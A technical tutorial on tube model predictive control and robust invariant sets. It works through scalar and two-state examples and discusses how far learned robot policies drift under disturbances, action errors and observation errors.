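# Tube Model Predictive Control and Funnels: Bounding Drift in Closed-Loop Systems and Learned Policies

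## How small errors grow or stay bounded in a feedback loop

Tube model predictive control keeps a machine or industrial process within its limits despite unpredictable outside disturbances. The controller plans a trajectory as if there were no disturbances, and engineers calculate beforehand how far the real system can stray from it. The tube is this range of possible deviations, centred on the plan and moving along it. Robotics uses a similar idea called a funnel, a region around a trajectory that changes shape over time. A system that starts inside the funnel stays inside until the trajectory ends. Both come with a proof that covers every disturbance up to a stated size, whereas a simulation covers only the disturbances tested.

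Engineers developed these methods for controllers they could write down as a formula or an optimisation problem, but many robots now run on neural networks that learned from demonstrations or trial and error. This raises the questions of how engineers compute the bound on drift and whether such a bound is possible for a learned policy.

### Three places where an error can enter

The *state* x is the list of numbers one has to know about a system to predict what it does next. For a cart on a rail these are its position and velocity. The *input* u, which the machine-learning literature calls the action, is whatever the controller gets to set, such as the force of a motor. Time runs in steps, and the *dynamics* f give the next state, written x+, from the present state and input:

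x+ = f(x, u) + w

A *feedback policy* is a rule u = π(x) that picks the input from the current state. It can be a one-line formula or a large neural network. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" and "feedback controller" for the same thing. The alternative is open-loop control, which fixes a sequence of inputs in advance and applies it whatever happens.

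The last term, w, is the *disturbance*. Schoellig and colleagues use it for both outside influences, such as wind and friction, and errors in the model f. A disturbance changes the state directly. The guarantees of robust control assume that w lies in some bounded set W at every step. In their textbook *Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2020) warn that their robust controllers may fail once a real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound.

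An *action error* d is the difference between the action applied and the action a reference controller would have applied in the same state. A worn motor can cause one, as can a neural network that copies a controller imperfectly. The error enters through the input, giving f(x, u + d) + w. If the dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in input moves the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change, then a bounded action error acts as one more bounded disturbance. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that a learned controller close to an optimal one keeps the optimal one's robustness. The proof assumes that the optimal controller is exponentially stabilising and that the learned one stays close to it at every state the learned one reaches. A low average error on training data does not establish the second assumption.

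An *observation error* ν corrupts the policy's input, so the policy computes π(x + ν) while the system evolves from the true state x. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car with a wrong GPS reading. The error doesn't move the car, but the car plans its route from the wrong position, and that route runs into a wall. An observation error therefore affects the state only through the action, and the damage depends on how sharply the policy's output changes with its input. An open-loop replay is unaffected because it ignores observations.

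When the sensors don't measure the whole state, the controller needs an estimator, and the drift splits into two parts. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) separates the estimation error (real state minus estimate) from the control error (estimate minus plan). The disturbance w directly affects only the estimation error and reaches the control error later, through the estimator's corrections. Measurement noise affects both errors at once. The examples below assume that the controller measures the whole state directly.

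### A system with one number for a state

Take the system

x+ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

With no input and no disturbance, the state grows by a fifth at every step, so the system is mildly unstable. Suppose we plan a trajectory using the model without the disturbance. This plan, or *nominal trajectory*, consists of states z and inputs v with z+ = 1.2z + v. The drift is the *error* e = x − z, which starts at zero.

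Replaying the planned inputs means u = v. Subtracting the plan from the real system gives e+ = 1.2e + w. The worst case is a disturbance that pushes at full strength in the same direction every time, and the error after n steps can then reach

0.1(1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2^(n−1)) = 0.1(1.2^n − 1)/0.2,

which is about 2.6 at n = 10.

Adding a correction, called *ancillary feedback*, pulls the real state back towards the nominal one. The input becomes u = v − 0.7(x − z), and the error now obeys e+ = 0.5e + w. If |e| is at most 0.2, the next error is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the error never leaves that bound.

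| Steps | Largest error, replay | Largest error, feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 18.67 | 0.20 |

The disturbance is the same in both columns, but the factor multiplying e has changed from 1.2 to 0.5. That factor belongs to the closed loop, which includes both the system and the policy. For any loop e+ = ae + w with this disturbance, the error stays within 0.1/(1 − |a|) if |a| < 1, grows by 0.1 a step if a = 1, and grows exponentially if a > 1. So a bound on the error added at each step does not by itself bound the drift.

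Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl work through the borderline case x+ = x + u + w, with w anywhere between −1 and 1. Replaying the planned inputs gives a gap of 2N between the highest and lowest possible states after N steps. Under optimal feedback, the gap levels off at about 3.24, even though the feedback was designed without considering the disturbance. Tube methods build on this by using the planned input to steer the nominal trajectory and feedback on the error to keep the real trajectory near it. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2021) describe this division of roles as a key feature of the approach in *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints*.

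Action and observation errors go into the same sum. An action error of up to 0.1 on top of the disturbance raises the cap under feedback from 0.2 to 0.4. An observation error of up to 0.1 is multiplied by the gain of −0.7, so it shifts the action by up to 0.07 and raises the cap from 0.2 to 0.17/0.5 = 0.34.

For systems with many state variables, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses exponential incremental input-to-state stability. This property bounds the gap between two runs of the same system that have different starting states and inputs. The gap is at most a constant C times the sum of the initial gap and all past input differences, each multiplied by a factor ρ < 1 for every step since it occurred. Setting C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and an input difference of 0.1 per step gives the same cap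 of 0.2 as before. C can exceed 1, in which case an error may grow for a while before it decays.

### Adding and subtracting sets

When a system has several state variables, the bound on its drift is a set of vectors, which engineers need to add to a plan and subtract from a limit. *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025) defines both operations. The *Minkowski sum* A ⊕ B contains every a + b with a from A and b from B. For example, [−1, 1] ⊕ [−0.2, 0.2] = [−1.2, 1.2]. The *Pontryagin difference* A ⊖ B contains every point that stays in A no matter which element of B you add to it. For example, [−1, 1] ⊖ [−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.8, 0.8].

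In the scalar example, the sum is the set of states the real system can reach if the plan stays within 1 of the origin and the drift within 0.2. The difference is the set the plan must stay in to keep the real state within 1. Under replay, the drift can reach 2.6 after ten steps, so the difference is empty and no plan is safe. Finding a set that contains the drift is harder in several dimensions than on a line, and the theory of invariant sets addresses this problem.

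### Lyapunov functions, LQR and MPC

A *Lyapunov function* V is a kind of energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step of the closed loop. Finding such a function proves that the system settles at its target, without the need to simulate any trajectories. In the example under feedback, V(e) = e² works because, without a disturbance, it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. With the disturbance, it still falls whenever |e| exceeds 0.2. The region e² ≤ 0.04, a *sublevel set* of V, is again the interval from −0.2 to 0.2.

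A loop with this behaviour is *input-to-state stable*. Schoellig and colleagues define this property by a bound with two terms, one that starts from the initial error and fades, and one that depends on the largest disturbance. Here the bound is |e(n)| ≤ 0.5^n |e(0)| + 2 max|w|. Tedrake (2024) explains in his MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics*, that this style of analysis is useful in practice because optimal control of a nonlinear system is hard to compute, and an engineer would often be content with any controller guaranteed to achieve the task.

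The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the standard method for designing a controller for a linear system. In the University of Washington's *LQR notes*, the designer chooses a cost that is quadratic in state and input, and the method returns the mapping from states to inputs that minimises the total cost. The gain of −0.7 above is what LQR gives for a cost of 0.56x² + u² per step. The total cost from a state onwards, called the cost-to-go, is then 1.4x². The cost-to-go is also a Lyapunov function, and the documentation of the DFKI-RIC Underactuated Lab, a German robotics group, uses it as one to estimate the region from which an LQR controller can still recover.

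Unlike LQR, *model predictive control* (MPC) accounts for limits such as a maximum motor force. At every step, a computer uses the model to forecast the system over a finite horizon, searches for the lowest-cost input sequence that respects the limits, and applies only the first input. It then measures the new state and repeats the process. Ordinary MPC leaves the disturbance out of its forecast, so if a plan runs right along a limit, the disturbance can push the real system past it.

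### Policies learned from data

A *reinforcement learning (RL) policy* is learned by trial and error. Training runs the policy, usually in a simulator, scores the results with a reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The common model-free algorithms require no knowledge of the dynamics. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods and list "none intrinsic" for this one.

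For such a policy, one can compute a *per-step certificate*, a proof that its action at a given state changes by at most a stated amount when its observation changes within a stated bound. The certificate is trivial for the linear feedback above, where an observation error of 0.1 changes the action by at most 0.07. It is harder to compute for a neural network, and it still covers only one action, so it doesn't bound the trajectory by itself.

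Other policies learn by imitation, from an expert's recorded states and actions. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tried to measure something like the factor a for simulated robot arms running such policies. Goyal perturbed one action slightly, compared the run with an undisturbed one, and fitted a growth rate for the error over the next 24 steps. A state counted as amplifying if the fitted rate was statistically clear and implied that the error at least doubled over those steps, and as contracting if it was statistically clear and implied that the error at least halved. On recorded demonstrations of a simple lifting task, with the remaining actions replayed without feedback, 21.1% of states amplified the error, none contracted it, and the rest were undecided. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step did not help much. In each task with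 a trained policy, between 3 and 88 states clearly contracted the error, while hundreds did not.

On the lifting task, the amplifying share rises to 69.7% when the fit covers 8 steps instead of 24, because the runs separate quickly and then tend to level off. These figures are therefore not proof of unbounded drift. But a tube argument requires a loop that shrinks errors, and on this evidence ordinary imitation training rarely produces one that clearly does.

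Copying the expert more closely may not prevent this growth. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth and stabilising, there are problems on which every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this. If the system itself may be unstable, as in the scalar example, there are problems on which no algorithm that learns from the expert's demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth. The proof for stable systems uses two systems, each with an expert who stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too similar for the learner to tell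 which system it faces, so any policy it picks fails on one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Given the dynamics, procedures exist that avoid the exponential growth, though they may require a prohibitive amount of computation.

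## Invariant sets that contain the error

With several state variables, the linear system from the scalar example becomes x+ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices and w is a vector from the set W. The plan follows z+ = Az + Bv, and the ancillary feedback is u = v + K(x − z), with K now a matrix of gains. Subtracting the plan from the real system gives

e+ = Ae + BKe + w = (A + BK)e + w.

The planned input v cancels, so the error obeys the same equation for every plan. Before the machine runs, engineers can therefore compute a single set that contains the error, then centre it on any plan they later choose. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, prove that this also works when the feedback on the error is nonlinear. The model must still be linear, because otherwise the drift depends on where the plan is. Below, Φ stands for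 A + BK.

### Four kinds of invariant set

A set is *invariant* if a system that starts in it stays in it. It is enough to check one step, because if every point of the set moves to a point of the set, the system also stays there at all later steps. Four versions exist, depending on whether there is a disturbance and whether the feedback law is already fixed.

| | No disturbance | Any disturbance from W |
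|---|---|---|
| Fixed feedback law | *Positively invariant*: Φe is in the set for every e in it | *Robust positively invariant (RPI)*: Φe + w is in the set for every e in it and every w in W |
| Free choice of input | *Control invariant*: for every e in the set, some allowed u puts Ae + Bu in the set | *Robust control invariant*: for every e in the set, some allowed u puts Ae + Bu + w in the set for every w in W |

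In the robust control invariant case, the controller has to choose u before w is known. Raković and Mayne also require each set to lie within the limits on the state.

The scalar system e+ = 1.2e + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and motor corrections limited to |u| ≤ 0.14, shows how the four kinds of invariance differ. Under the feedback u = −0.7e, the interval |e| ≤ 0.1 is positively invariant, because without disturbance the error halves at each step. It is not RPI, since a disturbance can take an error of 0.1 to 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The interval |e| ≤ 0.2 is RPI. If the input can be chosen freely, |e| ≤ 0.1 is robust control invariant, because u = −1.2e cancels the current error and leaves only the disturbance. The interval |e| ≤ 0.7 is control invariant but not robustly so. At 0.7 the full correction only holds the error in place (0.84 − 0.14 = 0.7), so any outward disturbance pushes it out of the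 interval.

A tube needs the robust kind, and the smaller the set, the more room the plan has.

### The smallest set that works

If the error starts at zero, the set of errors possible after n steps is

S(n) = W ⊕ ΦW ⊕ Φ²W ⊕ … ⊕ Φ^(n−1)W,

where ΦW contains Φw for every w in W. The latest disturbance enters in full, the one before it has passed through the loop once, and so on. Letting n go to infinity and including the boundary gives the *minimal RPI set*, written S∞ here.

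S∞ is invariant because multiplying it by Φ turns each term of the sum into the next, which leaves every term except the first, W, and the new disturbance adds W again. It is also minimal, meaning that every closed RPI set contains it. If the error starts anywhere in such a set, the effect of the starting point fades over time, and suitable disturbances bring the error arbitrarily close to any chosen point of S∞. Because the error stays in the set and the set is closed, the set also contains that point.

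Both arguments rely on the effect of old disturbances fading. This happens when Φ is stable, meaning all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. A disturbance of size r then contributes at most Cρ^i r to the error i steps later, for some constants C and ρ < 1, so no error in S∞ exceeds Cr/(1 − ρ).

Much of this theory predates its use in tube controllers. Ong and Gilbert, in *Outer Approximations of The Minimal Disturbance Invariant Set*, credit these facts about S∞ to Kolmanovsky and Gilbert (1998), in *Theory and computation of disturbance invariant sets for discrete-time linear systems*. That paper united scattered earlier results and focused mainly on the *maximal* RPI set, the largest one that fits within given state limits. The maximal set contains every starting point from which a fixed feedback law keeps the system within its limits forever, whereas the minimal set measures how far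 the disturbance can push the system from the plan. More recently, Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the maximal set to be non-empty when the system matrix is uncertain.

### A system with two state variables

Raković and Mayne test their controller on a system with A = [1 1; 0 1] and B = [1; 1], where the semicolon separates rows. Each component of the disturbance is at most 0.5 in magnitude. Written out, the error obeys

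e1+ = e1 + e2 + u + w1,
e2+ = e2 + u + w2,

where u now stands for the correction alone. The first component behaves like a position and the second like a velocity.

With the gain K = (−1, −1), the input is u = −e1 − e2, and the error equations become e1+ = w1 and e2+ = −e1 + w2, so Φ = [0 0; −1 0]. Since Φ² = 0, each disturbance disappears after two steps. Control engineers call such a gain *deadbeat*. The infinite sum reduces to two terms, S∞ = W ⊕ ΦW, which is exactly the rectangle |e1| ≤ 0.5, |e2| ≤ 1. The second component can reach 1 because it equals the latest w2 minus the previous w1.

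The feedback's control effort is |e1 + e2|, which reaches 1.5 in the corner of the rectangle. *Stochastic and Robust MPC for Bipedal Locomotion* (Gazar, Khadiv and colleagues, 2020) applies deadbeat gains to a model of a walking robot and computes this effort as KW, the feedback's response to the latest disturbance alone. For the system considered here, that method gives 1.0, a third too low, because it omits the response to the previous disturbance.

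### Computing the set when the sum does not end

For most gains the sum has infinitely many terms. Stopping early gives a set that is too small, since later disturbances can push the error out of it. Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, solved this by enlarging the truncated sum by a factor that makes it invariant.

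The method is to find a number of steps s and a factor α < 1 such that Φ^s W lies inside αW. After s steps, the effect of any disturbance is then no worse than that of a new disturbance scaled by α. The first s terms of S∞ add up to S(s), the next s fit inside αS(s), the s after those fit inside α²S(s), and so on. S∞ therefore lies inside (1 + α + α² + …)S(s) = S(s)/(1 − α).

The scaled set S(s)/(1 − α) is also RPI. Let S(s) = W ⊕ G, where G is the sum of all terms after the first. Applying Φ to S(s) gives G ⊕ Φ^s W, which lies inside G ⊕ αW. Scaling by 1/(1 − α) and adding the new disturbance set W gives G/(1 − α) ⊕ (α/(1 − α) + 1)W. The weight on W equals 1/(1 − α), so the next error stays inside the scaled set. Combining the two multiples of W requires W to be convex.

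As an example, take the gain K = (−0.72, −0.98), which Raković, Mayne and colleagues (2005), in *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems*, tried on the same system with a disturbance twice as large. For disturbances up to 0.5, the method gives:

| Terms s | Factor α | Bound on e1 | Bound on e2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
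| 3 | 0.055 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Infinite sum | – | 0.69 | 1.02 |

Every row gives a valid RPI set, and the excess soon becomes negligible. *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, by Kouramas, Raković and colleagues, describes how to choose s automatically. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the algorithm raises s by one at a time, computing the smallest possible α and the largest error M in S(s), until α ≤ ε/(ε + M). This guarantees that the set exceeds S∞ by at most ε. With ε = 0.02, the algorithm would stop here at s = 4. It solves only linear programmes until it stops, and then builds the set.

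Kouramas and colleagues also allow Φ to vary from step to step within a known family of matrices. The inclusion then has to hold for every product of s matrices from the family, so a family of two matrices gives 2^s products to check.

The number of state variables is the harder limit in practice. In a three-variable example by Ong and Gilbert, the number of inequalities describing S(n) rises from 36 with two terms to 238 with five. Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2024), in *Polyhedral Control Design*, note that the number of inequalities needed to approximate a general convex set grows exponentially with the dimension. Engineers avoid this growth by restricting the shape of the set. Trodden (2015), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, fixes the directions of the faces in advance and finds the smallest RPI set of that form with a single linear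 programme. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) uses zonotopes, which are sums of line segments and therefore quick to add. Both approaches are faster but produce somewhat looser sets, which are still valid bounds.

### Tube width against control effort

The choice of K affects both the size of the tube and how much input the feedback uses. Raković and Mayne optimise the two together, without limiting the feedback to a single linear gain. Their design sets the input's response to a disturbance at each of the five steps after it occurs, and requires the disturbance's effect to be zero at the end. They compute these responses with a linear programme. Since the controller measures only the error, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest sequence of disturbances that could have produced that error, then applies the responses to those disturbances.

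The response matrix they print gives the sizes in the last row below.

| Feedback | Largest e1 | Largest e2 | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = (−1, −1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| K = (−0.72, −0.98) | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Optimised responses | 0.925 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The optimised tube is almost twice as wide in e1 as the deadbeat one, but it needs about 40% less input. The limits are 1.85 for e1, 2 for e2 and 2.4 for the input. The linear programme minimises the fraction of the input limit used plus the larger of the two fractions of the state limits used. Deadbeat feedback already uses half of the e2 limit but only 27% of the e1 limit, so e1 can grow to half of its limit without increasing the objective. The programme uses this slack to reduce the correction, which leaves the plan 1.52 units of input instead of 0.9 once tube MPC tightens the input constraint.

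Gazar and colleagues recommend deadbeat gains to minimize the input needed, but here the deadbeat gain needs the most. In the scalar example, the deadbeat gain of −1.2 needs less input (0.12) than the gentler gain of −0.7 (0.14). No rule about gains holds for all systems, so the designer has to compute the sets and compare them.

### Action errors as disturbances

With an action error d from a set D, the input is u = v + K(x − z) + d, and the error equation becomes

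e+ = Φe + Bd + w.

The action error thus acts as an additional disturbance from BD, the set of all vectors Bd with d in D. Everything above still applies once W ⊕ BD replaces W. Under linear feedback, an observation error ν has the same effect as an action error d = Kν.

In the two-state system, let |d| ≤ δ. BD is then the line segment from (−δ, −δ) to (δ, δ). Under deadbeat feedback, the bound on e1 rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ, the bound on e2 from 1 to 1 + 2δ, and the bound on the correction from 1.5 to 1.5 + 3δ. If the plan rests at the origin and the input limit is 2.4, the correction and the action error together must satisfy 1.5 + 4δ ≤ 2.4, so the controller can tolerate action errors up to 0.225. *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets* (Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon, 2023) treats the general form of this inverse problem, computing a set of disturbances under which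 a stable system's outputs stay within given limits.

The bound on d needs to hold only at the states in the tube computed with W ⊕ BD, but it must hold at all of them. A system that starts in the tube then stays there, so it never reaches a state where the bound might fail.

When action errors are the only disturbance, BD is often flat, like the line segment above, and the scaling method then generally fails. With K = (−0.72, −0.98), the loop maps the direction (1, 1) to (0.30, −0.70), which no scaled copy of the segment contains, and later steps don't return it to the segment's line. Ong and Gilbert avoid this problem by enlarging S(n) slightly and taking the largest invariant subset of the result. The problem doesn't arise if W has some width in every direction.

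### Where the guarantee breaks down

**Unstable feedback loops.** If Φ has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more and W has some width in every direction, the disturbances can accumulate without limit, and no bounded RPI set exists. Replaying the planned inputs in the two-state system is an example, because K = 0 makes Φ equal to A, and both eigenvalues of A are 1. A constant disturbance of 0.5 in both components pushes e2 to 5 and e1 to 27.5 after ten steps. The scaling method can't produce a false guarantee here, because it needs an α below 1 and the smallest α for s steps is 1 + s. The sets S(n) still bound the error for any fixed number of steps, so a short task can have a tube, but the tube widens over time.

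If one disturbance falls outside W, then by linearity the error is the sum of what W alone could have caused and the fading effect of the excess. Under deadbeat feedback, if w1 reaches 2 once instead of 0.5, e1 can reach 2 and, one step later, e2 can reach 2.5. After that, the error is back in the rectangle. The system may violate its limits during those two steps. Raković and Mayne prove a similar recovery for their full controller, with an exponentially shrinking bound on the distance to the invariant set. Their proof applies only to states from which the planning problem still has a solution, and only if later disturbances stay within W.

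**Saturated inputs.** A motor at its limit applies less than the feedback law computes, so the error may not recover. In the scalar system with a limit of 0.14, the correction is just sufficient at the edge of the interval |e| ≤ 0.2. Suppose one disturbance of 0.15 pushes the error to 0.25. The feedback law computes a correction of 0.175, but the motor applies only 0.14. If the next disturbance is 0.1, the error becomes 0.3 − 0.14 + 0.1 = 0.26. The distance beyond 0.2 can then keep growing by a fifth at every step, even if all later disturbances stay within W. Without the input limit, that distance would halve at every step.

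A fixed linear feedback law therefore has an RPI set under given limits only if S∞ fits within them and the corrections it requires stay within the input limit. S∞ grows in proportion to W, so there is a threshold size of W above which no RPI set exists. Schulze Darup, Schaich and Cannon (2016) give an efficient algorithm to compute this threshold. For the deadbeat gain and the limits above, the input limit is reached first, when the disturbance is 1.6 times as large, or 0.8 per component, and the correction grows from 1.5 to 2.4.

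A different feedback law may still work beyond that point. Raković, Mayne and colleagues doubled the disturbance to 1 per component and kept the input limit of 2.4, with somewhat different state limits. The deadbeat gain then needed 3 units of input and the gain (−0.72, −0.98) needed 2.47, so both exceeded the input limit. They also violated the state limits. Two other linear gains met the input limit but not the state limits. The optimised responses met both, with corrections of at most 1.975.

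No policy works if the disturbances are large enough. A controller can keep the state within its limits forever from some starting point only if those limits contain a robust control invariant set. In the scalar system, such a set has to be at least as wide as the disturbance, from −0.1 to 0.1, and keeping an error of 0.1 inside it takes a correction of 0.12. If the controller can't apply that much correction, the worst-case disturbance eventually pushes the state outside its limits under any feedback law, including a neural network. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives formulas for disturbance sizes at which control is certain to fail in systems with many state variables. The result depends largely on the size of the unstable eigenvalues when the uncontrolled system is unstable, and more on the shapes of the limits when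 it is stable.

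## Tube model predictive control

An RPI set bounds how far disturbances can push a system from any plan. Tube MPC tightens the constraints by the size of that set, then finds a plan with ordinary MPC. *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations* (Zanon and Gros, 2021) describes the many variants of tube MPC as essentially variations on two schemes developed almost simultaneously. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001) used a tube that grows along the planning horizon. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) uses a tube called *rigid* because it surrounds the plan with the same set R at every step.

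### What the engineer computes in advance

The engineer first chooses a gain K that makes Φ = A + BK stable, then uses one of the methods in the previous section to compute an RPI set R for the error equation e+ = Φe + w.

The real state has to stay in a set X and the real input in a set U. The real state is z + e, with e anywhere in R, and the ancillary feedback adds Ke to the planned input. The plan must leave room for both, so it has to satisfy

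z ∈ X ⊖ R and v ∈ U ⊖ KR.

This step is called *constraint tightening*. If either tightened set is empty, no plan is safe with this K and R, and the engineer learns this before running the machine.

A plan covers only N steps, so it could satisfy every limit up to step N and still make a later violation unavoidable, like a car at full speed one metre from a wall. The plan therefore has to end in a *terminal set* Zf inside X ⊖ R, where a simple terminal control law, usually LQR, keeps the nominal state in Zf forever with inputs that stay in U ⊖ KR. The controller also needs a terminal cost Vf to account for everything after step N. Under the terminal law, Vf has to fall at each step by at least that step's cost ℓ, and the LQR cost-to-go meets this condition.

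### What the controller computes at every step

The controller measures x and minimises

ℓ(z0, v0) + … + ℓ(z(N−1), v(N−1)) + Vf(zN)

over the inputs v0, …, v(N−1) and the initial nominal state z0, subject to four conditions:

- x − z0 lies in R;
- the plan follows the model, so each nominal state is A times the previous one plus B times the previous input;
- the plan satisfies the tightened limits;
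- zN lies in Zf.

The controller then applies u = v0 + K(x − z0), measures the next state and starts again. With a quadratic cost and sets described by linear inequalities, the optimisation problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly. Compared with ordinary MPC, it adds the unknown z0 and the inequalities that describe R, and Raković and Mayne call the extra work marginal.

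The plan's initial state z0 need not equal the measured state x. Schwenkel and colleagues list three ways to set z0. Chisci and colleagues restart the plan at the measured state, so z0 = x. Mayne and Langson (2001) continue the old plan, so z0 is the nominal state predicted one step earlier. In the 2005 scheme, the optimisation can choose any z0 whose tube contains x.

Restarting at x doesn't work with a rigid tube. Take the scalar system x+ = 1.2x + u + w with K = −0.7, R = [−0.2, 0.2], and limits |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1. The planned state has to stay within ±0.8. If the plan holds the system at 0.8, a disturbance of 0.1 takes the real state to 0.9, which is within the real limit, but a new plan can't start there. Continuing the old plan avoids this problem but doesn't use the new measurement to update the plan. Choosing the starting state freely always allows the old plan and often allows a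 better one.

### Why the limits hold at every later step

Suppose the optimisation has a solution now, and let e = x − z0, which lies in R.

The state and input limits hold at this step. Since z0 is in X ⊖ R, adding any element of R to z0 gives a point in X. Because e is in R, x = z0 + e is in X. Similarly, v0 is in U ⊖ KR and Ke is in KR, so u = v0 + Ke is in U.

The tube also contains the next state. Subtracting the planned next state from the real one gives x+ − z1 = Φe + w, which is in R because R is robust positively invariant.

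It remains to show that the optimisation has a solution at the next step, which is *recursive feasibility*. The proof constructs one by shifting the old plan. The new plan starts at z1, uses the inputs v1, …, v(N−1), and adds one input at the end, the one that the terminal law gives at zN. It meets all four conditions:

- x+ − z1 lies in R, as just shown;
- the states z1, …, z(N−1) and their inputs already satisfied the tightened limits in the old plan;
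- zN is in Zf, so it satisfies the tightened limits, and so does the input that the terminal law gives there;
- the terminal law keeps the nominal state in Zf, so the new plan ends there too.

If the first step has a solution, then by induction every later step has one too, and the real system never violates its limits. The argument does not require the plan to be optimal, so a solver that runs out of time can return the shifted plan and the limits still hold.

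### Convergence despite the disturbance

The shifted plan also shows that the optimal cost decreases. It omits the first term of the old cost, ℓ(z0, v0), and adds one step at the end, whose stage cost is at most the resulting decrease in Vf. Its total cost is therefore lower than the old cost by at least ℓ(z0, v0). The optimal cost at the next step is no higher than that of the shifted plan, so it falls by at least the same amount, and the nominal state converges to the origin.

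The real state can't converge to the origin, because the disturbance never stops. It converges to R. Raković and Mayne define the property as *robust exponential stability* of R: there are constants c > 0 and γ < 1 such that, for every admissible sequence of disturbances,

distance from x(i) to R ≤ c γ^i × distance from x(0) to R.

When the state x is in R, the optimal nominal plan starts at the origin (z0 = 0) and stays there at zero cost, and the controller applies u = Kx, or its equivalent under the nonlinear feedback of Raković and Mayne. For the uncertain system, R plays the role that the origin plays for a system without disturbances.

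We can check this by hand in the scalar system, using the earlier LQR cost of 0.56z² + v² per step and cost-to-go of 1.4z². Under v = −0.7z, every nominal state in [−0.8, 0.8] halves at each step and needs an input of at most 0.56 in magnitude, so the whole interval can serve as the terminal set. From x = 1, the only admissible initial nominal state is z0 = 0.8. The next nominal state is 0.4, and the next real state is between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the disturbance.

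Suppose the disturbance pushed inwards and the state is 0.4. The old plan would keep the centre of the tube at 0.4, at a cost of 1.4 × 0.4² = 0.224. The optimisation moves the centre to 0.2, which reduces the cost to 0.056. If the disturbance pushed outwards and the state is 0.6, the centre has to stay at 0.4. In the worst case, the distance to R halves at each step (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on), so c = 1 and γ = 0.5.

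### How much room the plan loses

In the scalar system, R extends to 0.2 and the correction reaches 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. This leaves the plan 0.8 of the state limit and 0.86 of the input limit.

The two-state example of Raković and Mayne loses far more. Its limits are x1 ≤ 1.85, x2 ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 2.4. The state limits are one-sided, so the system may start far away on the negative side. Raković and Mayne start a simulation at (0.5, −8.5) and plan 21 steps ahead. For the three feedback designs compared in the previous section, tightening leaves the following:

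| Feedback | Limit on z1 | Limit on z2 | Limit on v | Fewest steps to bring z2 to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = (−1, −1) | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 9 |
| K = (−0.72, −0.98) | 1.16 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 7 |
| Optimised responses | 0.925 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 5 |

Here z1 and z2 are the components of the nominal state. The last column follows from the model, in which z2 changes by exactly v at each step. The tube lets the plan start at roughly −7.5, about 1 unit closer to zero than the real state, and the input limit sets how fast it can recover. The optimised feedback tightens each state limit by half, but the input limit matters more from this starting point. Near the limit on x1, the deadbeat gain would leave more room.

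The terminal law can differ from the ancillary feedback. Raković and Mayne use LQR as the terminal law and compute Zf, the largest set in which it satisfies the tightened limits. The real system then ends up in Zf ⊕ R, which is larger than R alone, so the controller can start from more states than if the plan had to end at the origin.

### Tubes that grow along the horizon

A rigid tube is wider than necessary at the start of the plan. The controller has just measured x, so if the plan starts at x, the error is initially zero and the set of possible errors grows only gradually toward the minimal RPI set. Chisci and colleagues therefore tighten the limits n steps ahead by S(n), the set of errors possible after n steps.

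Zanon and Gros compare the two schemes on an unstable system with x1+ = 1.1x1 + x2 + u + w1 and x2+ = 1.3x2 + u + w2. The limits are |x2| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 1, each disturbance is at most 0.1, and the feedback gain is about (−0.74, −1.09). The limits on the plan are then:

| Steps ahead | Limit on the second state | Limit on the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.75 |
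| 3 | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| Rigid tube, all steps | 1.69 | 0.66 |

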